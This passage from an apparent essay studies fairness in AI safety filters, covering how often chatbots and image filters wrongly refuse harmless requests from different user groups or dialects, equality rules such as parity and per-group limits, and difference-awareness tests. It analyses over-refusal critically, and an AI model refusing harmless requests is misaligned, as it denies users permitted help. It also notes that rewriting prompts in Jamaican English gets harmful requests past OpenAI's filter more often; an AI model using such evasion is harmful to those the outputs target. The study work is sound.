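Human review is different because reviewers' time is limited, so a loss for group A may be justified if group B's users gain more or have more at stake. Kuppler and colleagues' argument fits human review better than it fits refusals in general, since they assume a scarce resource that only one person can use at a time.

Even then, equal shares can be a mistake. Hertweck and colleagues describe ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive, when only forty units are available. If each person gets four, everyone dies. Similarly, suppose reviewers have 400 minutes to check 50 doubtful refusals, and a reliable check takes ten minutes. Giving each case eight minutes might produce no reliable checks, while choosing 40 cases by lottery would give every user an 80% chance of a proper review.

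When people use a chatbot's help to compete, its answers can be positional goods, which are valuable partly because other people don't have them. Thomsen's example of a positional good is a high place in an algorithm's ranking of applicants to a university that admits only 100.

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a total of 1,000 jobs, and all of them ask a chatbot for harmless help with their applications. The chatbot refuses 50 people in group A and 100 in group B. If applicants who get help are twice as likely to get a job as those who don't, group A ends up with about 13 more jobs than group B. Refusing another 50 people in group A would give each group 500 jobs.

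Group B gains six or seven jobs that group A loses, so this isn't pure leveling down. But answering another 50 people in group B would also give each group 500 jobs, without taking help away from anyone. The extra refusals are therefore defensible only if the developer can't fix the filter for B in time. They also deprive people of advice that can teach them something useful even if they don't get the job. And they achieve little if the applicants can ask another chatbot.

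### The message sent by unequal protection

Unequal protection from abuse can be insulting in itself. Thomsen imagines a hospital that uses its diagnostic program for majority patients and flips a coin for minority patients. Besides causing more wrong diagnoses, the policy does a separate kind of harm once people find out about it. Minority patients will feel neglected and humiliated, and other people may take the policy as a sign that these patients matter less.

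A safety system could have a similar effect. In an earlier example, a system refused 950 of 1,000 hateful requests about group X but only 800 of 1,000 about group Y. If this became public, members of Y could reasonably conclude that the company cared less about them. Relaxing the system for X would remove the difference, so here leveling down might seem to help the worse-served group.

Thomsen thinks developers have reason to promote equality for the sake of such benefits until the harm from lost accuracy outweighs them. Relaxing the system for X would be very unlikely to meet that standard. The system would produce 150 more hateful texts about X, which can also humiliate people, and it would still produce 200 about Y. Members of X would also learn that the company had chosen to withdraw their protection. Members of Y might feel less singled out, but they would have little reason to think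 that the company now cared about them.

The message that unequal treatment sends is a stronger reason for leveling down when the burden on everyone else is small. Suppose a chatbot asks users to explain their purpose whenever they mention Islam but not when they mention other religions. Muslims who ask about their own faith may feel that the chatbot treats them as suspects. The best solution is to drop the question. If the question prevents some serious harm, the developer could have the chatbot ask it about every religion. Other users would lose a few seconds, and Muslims would still have to answer, but the chatbot would no longer single them out.

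Airport screening has a similar justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Schauer's observation that all travelers put their bags through the scanner, although some pose less risk than others, and that many people see this as fair. The comparison supports asking everyone to go through a brief check, but it gives much less support to making everyone share the burden of wrongful refusals, because a traveler who passes the scanner still gets on the plane.

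## Closing a gap without harming the better-served group

A developer can sometimes close a gap by making the filter better at judging the worse-served group's requests. That group then gets fewer wrongful refusals, the filter lets through no more harmful requests than before, and the other group is no worse off. The most direct way to do this is to train the filter on more examples from the worse-served group.

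### Training on the missing dialects

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested this on filters that screen requests to image generators. They began with 4,616 prompts in standard American English. Of these, 2,216 asked for harmful images, and 2,400 were harmless and adapted from photo captions. They then used GPT-5.4 to rewrite each prompt in five other varieties of English, which gave six versions of each image request and 27,696 prompts in total.

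The table shows the results for NSFW-T, an open-source classifier, and for OpenAI's Moderation API:

| Variety of English | Harmless prompts flagged by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts missed by NSFW-T | Harmful prompts missed by OpenAI's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 15.58% | 28.38% | 69.99% |
| African American | 32.37% | 11.91% | 73.10% |
| Chicano | 43.75% | 23.87% | 71.84% |
| Singaporean | 21.29% | 25.94% | 71.48% |
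| Indian | 15.70% | 30.59% | 70.22% |
| Jamaican | 8.04% | 26.76% | 74.59% |

NSFW-T wrongly flagged harmless prompts almost three times as often in Chicano English as in standard English. A request for a photograph of an unmade bed scored 0.07 in standard English and 0.69 in African American English, well above the filter's threshold of 0.5. But speakers of standard English were not the best-served group, because NSFW-T wrongly flagged harmless prompts and missed harmful ones less often in Jamaican English.

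OpenAI's filter rarely flagged harmless prompts in any variety, but it missed harmful prompts more often when they were in dialect, especially Jamaican English. Raising the threshold for dialect prompts would therefore reduce NSFW-T's main problem, which is flagging harmless dialect prompts, but would cause OpenAI's filter to miss even more harmful ones.

Unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain these results. Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until, on a numerical measure of similarity, they differed from the originals about as much as the dialect versions did. The typos changed NSFW-T's false alarm rate by less than half a percentage point.

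They then retrained a classifier of the same design as NSFW-T on different mixes of standard English and dialect, always with the same total number of prompts. They counted each variety's harmful and harmless prompts as separate groups, which made 12 groups, and averaged the results over ten training runs:

| Training prompts | Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
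| 100% standard English | Ordinary | 95.04% | 68.17% |
| 99.5% standard English | Ordinary | 97.72% | 84.58% |
| 99.5% standard English | Balanced sampling | 98.70% | 90.79% |
| 99.5% standard English | GroupDRO | 98.73% | 91.50% |
| 99% standard English | Ordinary | 99.95% | 99.54% |
| Equal shares of all six varieties | Ordinary | 100.00% | 99.95% |

When every group had an equal share of the training prompts, the classifier was at least 99.95% accurate on average for each group. This was leveling up, since standard English also reached that accuracy even though it made up only a sixth of the prompts.

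The two other methods are for developers who have very little dialect data. Balanced sampling shows the classifier the scarce examples more often, so that each group contributes equally to every step of training. GroupDRO also does this, but it minimizes the loss for whichever group has the highest loss, while ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Balanced sampling accounted for 6.2 of the 6.9 points that GroupDRO added to the worst-served group's accuracy. But accuracy varied so much between training runs, with standard deviations of 17 to 20 points, that even the benefit of balanced sampling is uncertain.

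Kim and colleagues consider fully balanced data impractical for marginalized dialects because too little dialect data exists. Their results suggest that a developer may need much less than a balanced set. When 1% of the training prompts (about 40) were in dialect, ordinary training brought the worst-served group to 99.54%.

A real filter would probably need more than that. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, which may have made them unusually easy for the classifier to tell apart. GPT-5.4's versions of a dialect are also likely to be more uniform than real speech, and no native speakers checked them. Kim and colleagues retrained only one kind of text classifier, so other safeguards may respond differently.

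Using a different kind of safeguard can also narrow a gap, but it may make the system less safe. Kim and colleagues tested PromptGuard, which adds a safety signal to the prompt, and Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers the image as it forms. By a rough automatic measure, PromptGuard spoiled about 20% of images from harmless prompts in standard English and 50% in Chicano English. Safe Latent Diffusion spoiled at most about 1% in any variety of English. When the prompts were harmful, however, one image classifier still flagged more than half of Safe Latent Diffusion's images as harmful, compared with about 15% or less of PromptGuard's.

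Better training has also helped with reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) grouped users by whether their preferences were common or rare, not by demographics. They wanted to improve results for at least one group without worsening them for any. They trained a specialist model for each group and then trained a single model to reproduce the specialist models' judgments. The final model doesn't need to know which group a user belongs to.

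On one dataset, this method raised accuracy for the minority from 31.47% to 74.47%, while accuracy for the majority barely changed, from 78.76% to 78.72%. A simpler method, which gave the minority's examples more weight, achieved 72.73% for the minority but reduced the majority's accuracy to 76.38%, an unnecessary loss given the first method's results.

### Setting a limit for each group

Better data may take months to collect, and some groups' requests may remain harder to judge. Until the filter improves, the developer can only adjust how strict it is, and the result depends on the rule. Two possible rules for over-refusal are:

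- **Parity constraint:** the difference between the groups' over-refusal rates must be at most e.
- **Minimum rate constraint:** the filter must answer at least a share t of each group's harmless requests.

If the minimum t is 95%, no group's over-refusal rate can exceed 5%. Under either the parity constraint or the minimum, the developer looks for the filter with the lowest total loss that satisfies the rule. Refusing more of the better-served group's requests can satisfy the parity constraint, but it doesn't help the worse-served group reach the minimum.

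Mittelstadt and colleagues proposed minimum rate constraints and compared them with parity on a program that predicts whether people have high incomes. They raised the minimum share of correct decisions among people without high incomes, which corresponds to the share of harmless requests a filter answers. The worse-served group improved until it had almost caught up, and then both groups improved together.

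This approach usually loses more accuracy than a parity rule that leaves a gap of the same size, because it rules out harming the better-served group, which would sacrifice less accuracy. Setting a lower minimum can reduce the loss. When Mittelstadt and colleagues raised women's rate of favorable predictions only to the level it had reached under demographic parity, they left men's rate unchanged and retained more accuracy than parity did. They measured these results on the training data, so results on new cases could be less clear-cut.

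Some minimums cannot be met. A developer can always meet a limit on over-refusal by refusing fewer requests, but Goethals and colleagues note that it may be impossible to level up to equal precision.

### The filter example with a 5% limit

In the earlier example, groups A and B each send 10,000 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones, and one missed harmful request counts as much as 50 wrongful refusals. If the developer limits wrongful refusals to 5% of each group's harmless requests, the available thresholds with the lowest weighted total of errors keep A's rate at 2% and reduce B's from 8% to 5%.

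| Filter | Over-refusal rate (A, B) | Wrongful refusals (A, B) | Missed harmful requests (A + B) | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2%, 8% | 200, 800 | 20 + 20 | 3,000 |
| Parity at 8% | 8%, 8% | 800, 800 | 12 + 20 | 3,200 |
| Limit of 5% | 2%, 5% | 200, 500 | 20 + 30 | 3,200 |
| Parity at 2% | 2%, 2% | 200, 200 | 20 + 60 | 4,400 |
| Filter that judges B as well as A | 2%, 2% | 200, 200 | 20 + 20 | 2,400 |

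The 5% limit does the same total harm as parity at 8%, but it affects different people. It spares users in B 300 wrongful refusals and leaves nobody in A worse off. However, it lets through ten more harmful requests than the original filter and leaves a gap of three percentage points. Parity at 8% closes the gap, but only by making A worse off.

The original filter is still slightly better than the one with the limit by the developer's own weights, so the developer needs another reason to adopt the limit. One possible reason is priority for people who are badly served. If a wrongful refusal in B counts at least 1.67 times as much as one in A, avoiding 300 of them in B justifies letting ten more harmful requests through. Another is sufficiency, which supports the limit if having 95% of harmless requests answered is enough. Neither reason supports parity at 8%, which doesn't help B and puts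 A below the 95% standard too.

The last row of the table shows why better data should come first. A filter that judged B's requests as accurately as A's would remove the gap and do less harm overall than the original, so the developer would not have to choose between serving B's users and protecting the people whom harmful requests endanger.

### Rules that protect the better-served group

A minimum rate constraint doesn't guarantee that A keeps its 2%. In their paper on *OxonFair*, a free toolkit that sets a separate threshold for each group, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) warn that a group above the minimum can lose ground if this improves overall accuracy. In the filter example, this would happen if the developer considered a missed harmful request worse than 60 wrongful refusals. By that weighting, moving A from 2% to 5% would reduce the total harm from errors, and the limit would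 allow it.

OxonFair can prevent such losses by allowing each group's rate of positive decisions to move in only one direction. Since a filter's positive decision is a refusal, the developer could allow only changes that reduce refusals. No group would then have more of its harmless requests refused, but more harmful requests could get through. Allowing only increases in refusals would have the opposite effect. Adjusting thresholds alone can't guarantee that neither type of error rises.

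When the group behind a request is unknown, OxonFair can estimate it with a second classifier. Delaney and colleagues tested this approach on filters for hate speech and toxic comments, and found that using people's recorded groups instead of estimates didn't reliably improve the results. They concluded that the main limitation was probably the scarcity of toxic examples.

Minimax training, such as GroupDRO, tries to help the worst-served group by minimizing the highest group loss, without setting a standard in advance. Delaney and colleagues cite a finding that this often makes little difference for powerful models, because ordinary training already does about as well as it can for each demographic group. It matters more when developers also divide the groups by the correct answer, as Kim and colleagues did with harmful and harmless prompts. In a test on income predictions, minimax training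 raised the lowest accuracy of any such group from 59.6% to 77.9% but reduced overall accuracy from 86.6% to 84.1%.

Minimax training doesn't rule out leveling down either. In the filter example, B's requests cause a total harm of 1,800 when B's over-refusal rate is 8%, and more at 5% or 2%. A's requests cause a harm of 1,200 at 2% and 1,400 at 8%. A developer who looks only at the worst-served group sees a harm of 1,800 whether A's rate is 2% or 8%, and so has no reason to prefer 2%. Following earlier researchers, Delaney and colleagues avoid this by choosing the solution with the highest overall accuracy among those that are best for the worst-served group.

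A related method minimizes the largest shortfall between any group's result and the best result possible for that group, which can harm a group. Suppose the current model is one point below the best possible accuracy for one group and ten points below it for another. A model that is four points below the best for both would reduce the largest shortfall from ten points to four, but it would be three points less accurate for the first group than the current model.

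*Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) avoids harming the better-served group by measuring each group's improvement relative to how much that group could improve. It then chooses the model that makes the smallest relative improvement as large as possible. Keeping the current model would give every group an improvement of zero, so the chosen model can't leave any group worse off than it is now.

Someone who wants both equality and protection can require that the groups' over-refusal rates match and that neither rises above its original level. Of the options available before the filter improves, only parity at 2% meets both conditions, and it lets through 40 more harmful requests than the original filter. Giving up full equality makes it possible to let through far fewer additional harmful requests. The theory of optimal decision rules allows for this, since *Fairness vs Performance* extends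 it to partial parity and to rules that don't aim at equality.

Preventing a drop in the total benefit protects the better-served group less than preventing a drop for each group. Joachim Baumann's thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, includes a simulation of online ads in which other advertisers compete strongly for women's attention. When the platform had to show an ad to women and men at equal rates, the cheapest way to comply was to show it to fewer men without showing it to more women. When the platform also had to keep the total number of views the same as before, women saw the ad more often, but men still saw it less often, and the platform paid more of the cost. Imana and colleagues recommend that regulators explicitly address the risk of leveling down in any future rules for ad delivery.

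Keeping the total number of wrongful refusals fixed would not be enough to protect users in the filter example, since parity at 5% leaves the total at 1,000 but moves 300 refusals from group B to group A.

One weakness of rules that protect every group is that they treat the starting point as acceptable. Suppose the developer later decides that a missed harmful request is as bad as 80 wrongful refusals. A stricter filter that raised A's over-refusal rate to 5% would then be justified for safety, since it would catch five more harmful requests while adding 300 wrongful refusals. A strict ban on making A worse off would prevent that correction. The developer should therefore first decide how strict the filter should be for safety, then use that as the baseline.

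### Who sets the standard

A limit of 8% would require no change to the original filter, so a developer who sets the limit after seeing the results can choose one that the filter already meets. A parity rule prevents this because the original gap is six points whatever limit the developer prefers. But the parity rule doesn't restrict how high the shared rate can be.

Goethals and colleagues point out that people who deploy models often already have to agree on an acceptable overall level of harm, such as the share of early cancers a screening program may miss. A similar process could set a limit for each group. The limit can't be zero, because a filter that never refuses a harmless request would probably let through a lot of harm. Mittelstadt and colleagues want people to set such standards by discussing each use rather than by choosing whatever is mathematically convenient. For a filter,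 that discussion should include people likely to suffer from harmful answers as well as users who are wrongly refused.

A's 2% over-refusal rate is a useful reference point because it shows that low rates are possible for some requests, but it may not be a suitable limit for B. Requiring 2% for B before the filter improves would triple the number of B's harmful requests that get through, from 20 to 60. A developer could set the limit at 5% for now and commit to lowering it as the filter improves.

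Small samples also make it difficult to check whether each group meets the limit. If a filter's true over-refusal rate is 5%, a test with 400 harmless requests could easily measure anywhere from 3% to 7%. The groups with the least training data are often also the hardest to test, so a filter may seem to meet the limit for them only because the test was too small.

### What the remaining gap means

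Under the 5% limit, users in B still get wrongful refusals two and a half times as often as users in A. They could reasonably ask why the filter allows only 95% of their harmless requests when it allows 98% of A's. If the developer built the filter mainly for users in A, the remaining gap would be a sign of that neglect, and meeting the limit wouldn't excuse it.

This is a good reason to keep measuring the gap, but not to close it by refusing more of A's requests. The developer can publish both groups' rates, explain why the difference remains and say what it is doing about it. If B's users write in a dialect that was missing from the training data, the study by Kim and colleagues suggests the problem may be fixable. If no amount of data helps, B's users have less reason to see the gap as a sign of indifference, although it still harms them.

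The limit also leads to 300 fewer refusals of harmless questions from B's users than parity at 8% does. Most users notice when a chatbot refuses a harmless question, even though they never see its error rates.

### Who bears the extra harm

The most serious objection to the limit is that the system answers ten additional harmful requests. Nobody in A gets more refusals, but the change that improves service for B can harm people other than those asking. If the requests are for abusive messages, for example, it harms the targets, whichever group they belong to.

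A rule that protects user groups doesn't protect everyone. The developer could add a limit on missed harmful requests, but with the current filter, B can't have both an over-refusal rate of 5% and only 20 missed harmful requests. Meeting both targets would require changing something else, and the developer is usually in the best position to pay for that change.

One option is human review. Lowering B's over-refusal rate from 8% to 5% means answering 310 requests that the original filter refused, 300 of them harmless and ten harmful. If reviewers judged all 310 correctly, B's rate would fall to 5% and no additional harmful requests would get through. The total cost would fall to 2,700, not counting the reviewers' time, which would be about 52 hours at ten minutes per request.

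Protecting the better-served group can require a larger budget in other fields too. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) examines how to distribute the benefits of environmental policy between areas with more and less poverty. Its fairest policies reduced the benefit to areas with less poverty. Guaranteeing those areas as much benefit as the most efficient policy would give them on a 20% budget required a budget of at least 30%. Even then, the gap between the areas was larger than it would have been without the guarantee.

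## Which equality rule fits which safety behavior

A limit on wrongful refusals protects the people making requests, but it can put others at risk from harmful requests. A rule that suits one kind of request may therefore be wrong for another. The choice of rule depends mainly on who is harmed by a mistake, whether one person's loss can help someone else, and whether anyone can tell which demographic group is involved.

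### Harmless requests from different user groups

When a chatbot refuses a harmless request, the person asking bears nearly all of the loss. Refusing one user rarely helps another, so there is little reason to spread refusals evenly across users.

Demographic parity is a poor rule for refusals of harmless requests, because even a perfect filter violates it when a larger share of one group's requests is harmful. Requiring equal compliance rates on harmful requests doesn't help either, because that rule doesn't measure how the system treats harmless ones.

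Equal over-refusal is a stronger candidate because it counts only mistakes, but a developer can satisfy it by leveling down, that is, by wrongly refusing more requests from the better-served groups. A per-group standard that sets a maximum over-refusal rate for every group gives the developer no reason to do that. It seems the better rule, provided that the developer publishes each group's rate, since a high maximum can allow a large gap between groups.

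Both rules can mislead when groups ask about different subjects. Suppose a filter wrongly refuses 10% of harmless biology questions and 0.1% of other harmless requests, regardless of group. If biology makes up 10% of group A's harmless requests and 1% of group B's, the over-refusal rates are about 1.1% for A and 0.2% for B. Refusing more of B's gardening questions would close the gap without helping anyone who asks about biology. Comparing the groups within each subject would show that the filter treats them alike, though it may still be too strict about biology.

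Paired prompts avoid this problem. A tester sends the same request twice, changes only the user's name or stated identity, and checks whether the system treats both versions the same. This requires no information about real users, but critics object to what such tests hold fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Beigang to compare matched people who differ only in their group. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann doubt that anyone can isolate race or sex from other traits. For example, a hiring program that doesn't know applicants' sex may favor math majors, and society steers men toward math and women away from it.

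The objection also applies to chatbots. A chatbot that treats users named Emily and Lakisha alike may still refuse requests written in African American English more often, and a test that changes only the name will not detect this. Testers should vary the dialect as well, and record how often the chatbot refuses both versions, because one that refuses everything passes any test of identical treatment.

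### Hateful requests about different target groups

When a system writes a hateful text, it harms the people the text is about. The request usually names them, so a developer can measure how well the system protects each group without knowing anything about the user. Equal over-refusal does not measure this protection, and demographic parity counts hateful and harmless requests together.

The strongest argument for requiring equal harmful compliance rates across target groups is that people can reasonably take weaker protection as a sign that a company cares less about them. But a company can also meet that requirement by protecting the other groups less. Doing so wouldn't help it meet a maximum rate that applies to every group. With a maximum of 5%, a system could comply with 1% of hateful requests about Muslims and 5% of those about Canadians, but not with 20% of those about women.

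Paired prompts, which put different groups into the same hateful sentence, are good at revealing inconsistency. But a rule of identical treatment assumes that the sentence does equal harm whichever group it is about. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reject that assumption in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, suggesting that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may do more harm than calling a girl one. They add that relative harm matters even to people who want both remarks removed, because moderators mostly decide how far to escalate a case, not just whether to delete something.

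A developer can set a lower per-group maximum for groups that abuse harms more. But the developer might also use this unequal harm to excuse whatever differences the system already has. Setting the maximums before testing would make that harder.

Models seem poor at judging relative harm. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna 1,000 questions in which one of two assumptions matched a stereotype and so counted as more harmful. The model chose that assumption 17.2% of the time, about half as often as random guessing would. It mostly treated the two as equally harmful or chose the wrong one. A model's refusals might still reflect differences in harm that its answers don't, but the result makes it less likely that high refusal rates for stigmatized groups come from a careful weighing of harm. If the system is reacting to group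 names, it will also refuse harmless requests about those groups, so it needs a limit on those refusals as well.

### Requests that could seriously harm other people

Some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, could lead to many deaths. The victims could belong to any group, and the harm to them is the same whoever asked. A strict filter denies some people answers to harmless questions, but it can protect others because it also stops some dangerous requests.

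That protection can make a model less useful. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when independent testing triggered its safeguards. On a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 completed 22.8% of those it handled itself. The success rate was 17.6% on tasks its safeguards sent to a weaker model. Those tasks may have been harder, but a user can get a worse result even when the system doesn't refuse.

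Demographic parity works worst for refusing dangerous requests, because a developer might satisfy it by answering dangerous requests from one group. Requiring equal over-refusal rates similarly tempts developers to relax the filter for whichever group has more false alarms. A better starting point is a single risk threshold for everyone, even if over-refusal rates then differ between groups.

The case for equal harmful compliance across user groups is stronger than it first appears, because attackers can choose how they write. In tests by Kim and colleagues, OpenAI's image filter missed harmful prompts most often in Jamaican English. Anyone can ask a chatbot to rewrite a prompt in Jamaican English, so the highest miss rate is a better guide to the danger than the average. But missing more prompts in standard English would also equalize the rates, and it would make everyone less safe. A maximum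 miss rate for every dialect and phrasing fits the problem better.

Paired prompts can check whether a user's name or religion changes the decision. They shouldn't rule out vetting, such as Anthropic's practice of giving approved users looser filters. Vetting is compatible with a single threshold because reliable evidence about a user lowers the estimated risk of their requests.

Vetting can still favor people with conventional credentials. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes what Grant calls "evidentiary unfairness": disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so those who are low-risk struggle to show it. An independent researcher without a university address could have the same trouble getting access to a biology model. The developer can reduce the problem by accepting other kinds of evidence, without raising the risk threshold for a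 whole demographic group.

### Questions where a difference between groups matters

Some questions have different correct answers for different groups. If an American clothing store bans headwear at work, the law may require it to make an exception for a job applicant's hijab but not for a baseball cap. A model that treats the two alike gives bad legal advice, which harms the user and possibly the applicant. The user states the relevant group in the question, and a wrong answer about one group doesn't help another.

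Wang and colleagues use the term "difference awareness" for the ability to recognize when groups should be treated differently. They reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that equal treatment was the ideal in 32 of them. They then wrote eight tests of 2,000 questions each. In half of the questions, the answer should differ between groups, and in the rest it should not. Four of the tests are factual, covering subjects such as US law and asylum, and four depend on values, covering subjects such as affirmative action and cultural appropriation.

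They use two measures:

- difference awareness = questions where the model picks the correct group ÷ all questions where the groups differ
- contextual awareness = questions where the model picks the correct group ÷ (those questions + questions where it picks a group but should treat both the same)

Suppose a model picks the correct group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, and wrongly picks a group in 200 of the others. Its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60%, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ 800 = 75%. A model that always treats groups the same would score zero on difference awareness but get a perfect score on a paired-prompt test.

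Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9B scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two existing fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased usually made their difference awareness worse, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation would then deny it. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences also led them to find differences where they shouldn't have.

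Zhang and colleagues repeated the four value-based tests in October 2026 with newer models. The affirmative action test asks, for example, whether there should be a special effort to recruit Black or White Americans into an occupation. It counts such an effort as correct where a group is underrepresented. The results for GPT-5.6 Luna, worked out from the published percentages, show how hard it is to get both kinds of question right:

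| Method | Correct where groups differ (of 1,000) | Correct where they don't (of 1,000) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 768 | 440 | 60.4% |
| Second attempt, with an instruction to be unbiased | 48 | 1,000 | 52.4% |
| Decide first whether the group matters | 897 | 140 | 51.9% |

After the instruction to be unbiased, the model recommended equal treatment almost every time. Some of the change may come from asking twice, because the paper's tables contradict each other about what happened when Zhang and colleagues simply repeated the question. In the third method, their own remedy, the model decides whether group membership is relevant before it answers. It judged membership relevant in 96.7% of the questions, when the correct share was half. The remedy worked better on the two tests about harmful assumptions and phrases, where it raised overall accuracy from below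 60% to about 69%.

Training can also improve difference awareness. *DART* (2026) describes a method that raised a small Llama model's accuracy from 39.0% to 68.8%. Gains in accuracy tended to make the model's explanations more harmful, and a further round of training was designed to correct this. The harm was difficult to measure because automatic judges can mistake a necessary mention of a group for abuse.

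A deeper problem with the value-based tests is that people disagree about the correct answers. Someone who opposes affirmative action would always count equal treatment as correct. Wang and colleagues accept this and recommend that people choose the tests that match their purpose and values. Questions about what the law requires leave much less room for such a choice.

Rules about refusal rates don't define a good answer. A model that refuses every question about the US draft, which has applied only to men, satisfies every such rule except a limit on over-refusal, as long as it gets as many questions about women as about men. For questions about demographic groups, the best rule is a minimum accuracy, both where the groups differ and where they don't. Paired prompts still have a limited use, because a model should be as willing to answer a question about women as the same question about men,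 even when the correct answers differ.

### The ratio of the two errors

A developer could compare how a system balances the two errors across groups instead of equalizing either error rate. *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* (Babic and Johnson King, 2023) argues that a decision maker who cares less about one group will apply a different threshold to it.

Suppose a developer considers a missed harmful request as bad as 50 wrongful refusals when the user is in group A, but as bad as 100 when the user is in group B. The filter should then refuse A's requests when the chance of harm exceeds about 2%, and B's when it exceeds about 1%. In effect, the developer cares half as much about wrongly refusing someone in B. Outsiders can't observe that attitude, so Babic and Johnson King look for signs of it in the ratio of the two errors.

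*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) explains why the balance between false alarms and misses matters. Airport security accepts many false alarms because missing a terrorist could lead to deaths, while criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Applying the first standard to one race and the second to another would plainly be unjust. But base rates also affect the ratio of false alarms to misses, so a difference in that ratio between races doesn't prove that they were held to different standards.

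The result also depends on whether the ratio is calculated from error rates or from numbers of errors. If a filter has the same error rates for both groups, dividing one rate by the other, as Hellman does, gives both groups the same ratio. Dividing the number of wrongful refusals by the number of misses gives a higher ratio for the group with the lower base rate.

Requiring groups to have the same ratio of missed harmful requests to wrongly refused harmless ones can do harm. Suppose a filter misses 10% of harmful requests from each group and wrongly refuses 5% of A's harmless requests and 10% of B's. Refusing 10% of A's harmless requests would equalize the ratios by leveling down. Letting through 20% of B's harmful requests would also equalize them. The ratio also doesn't show how many errors a group suffers, since error rates of 1% and 2% have the same ratio as rates of 10% and 20%.

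### A gap as a reason to investigate

Hellman recommends a more modest use for the ratio. When the ratio differs between groups, an organization has an extra reason to spend money checking its data, which may be inaccurate or may reflect an earlier injustice. The same approach suits gaps in over-refusal and harmful compliance.

A developer who finds such a gap can first repeat the test with identical wording for each group. When Wang and Song did this with hate speech classifiers, one gap shrank by nearly half. Reviewers who know the relevant dialect can then check whether the test's labels are right. The developer can also compare requests that carry the same risk. If the filter refuses those from one group more often, it is applying different standards. If it doesn't, the filter may be worse at telling one group's harmless requests from its harmful ones, in which case the developer needs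 better data.

A parity target forces a company to act, whereas a company that only promises to investigate gaps could do so forever and change nothing. To address this, the company can announce in advance how large a gap will trigger an investigation, when it will publish the findings and what maximum error rate it will accept for each group in the meantime. These commitments put pressure on the company without rewarding it for making the better-served group worse off.

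### When nobody knows the user's group

Rules for user groups are hard to apply because a chatbot seldom knows a user's race, religion or sexual orientation. It could guess from names or writing style, but the guesses would often be wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users belong to group B, and a classifier recognizes 80 of them but also mislabels 10% of the other 900. It would place 170 people in group B, 90 of them wrongly, so a special threshold for B would apply mostly to people outside the group and would miss 20 of its members.

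Correct guesses cause problems too. Users may not want a company to record their sexual orientation or religion, and someone could later use the record to discriminate against them. EU data protection law puts special restrictions on this kind of information.

Different thresholds for different groups may also be illegal. Hellman thinks that requiring less certainty to convict a Black defendant than a white one would clearly be disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of a trait such as race. A filter that required less evidence of harm to refuse Black users than white users could be challenged on the same grounds, though it is unclear how far discrimination law covers a chatbot's refusals.

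Hellman argues that US law leaves more room for using race to make predictions accurate. For instance, unstable housing might predict reoffending for white people but not for Black people, and a program with information about race could account for that. A filter could similarly learn that a phrase is a threat in one dialect and a joke in another, using the text alone and without identifying the user's race. Wang and colleagues note that US law has been moving toward ignoring group differences, but they don't think this necessarily rules out algorithms that recognize those differences.

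Testing a system requires much less personal information than adjusting it for each user. Developers can test with invented names, versions of the same prompt in different dialects, and volunteers who describe themselves. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) recommends that model developers disclose whom they serve and study how their choices affect fairness, while the companies that build products on those models, and are closer to users, test how different people fare.

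### What developers test and publish

The bias tests in developers' 2026 system cards mostly measure something other than refusals. The bias chapter of OpenAI's July card for GPT-5.6 has one test, First-Person Fairness, which shares its name with the company's earlier study of how ChatGPT answers users with different names. Anthropic's June card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers political even-handedness and BBQ, a question-answering test for stereotypes. Its tests of harmful and harmless requests are in a separate section.

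Anthropic's July summary for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's over-refusal rate is among the lowest of any recent model. OpenAI's September overview of GPT-6 Astra reports that the model handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. Neither headline claim includes refusal rates for each demographic group or the gap between groups, so neither rules out a worse result for one group.

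Age is an exception, because safety standards for teenagers are meant to treat them differently from adults. In August, OpenAI published its first dedicated tests of whether a model meets such standards. In practice, these tests apply a per-group standard, since they check whether the model is safe enough for users under 18, not whether it treats them the same as adults.

Anthropic's political test uses paired prompts, which make the same request from opposing viewpoints. Fortune (2025) reported even-handedness scores of 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. A model could treat both sides alike by refusing both, so it matters that Anthropic also measures refusals. A test of demographic groups could likewise report both even-handedness and refusals.

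*HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) combines 12 tests into one score out of 100, weighting unfairness by how much harm it could do. Compared with tests for chatbots and news summaries, tests in education, translation and recommendations count twice as much, and tests in medicine, law, recruitment and mental health count three times as much. Weighting by harm is sensible in principle, but a low weight for chatbots would be wrong where people rely on them for urgent advice.

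The score is less useful for detecting leveling down. It uses the gap in accuracy between groups for clinical questions and the gap in acceptance rates for recruitment. A model could therefore improve on those tests by serving everyone equally badly. The main results give one score per model on each test rather than separate results for each group, and none of the 12 tests measures refusals.

The weights also matter less than the paper suggests. Mekky and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 falls from second place to fourth when they apply the weights. But their unweighted totals match the models' scores on BBQ alone, apparently by mistake. Averaging all 12 published scores puts GPT-4.1 fifth out of eight, with or without the weights.

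### Matching the rules to the behaviors

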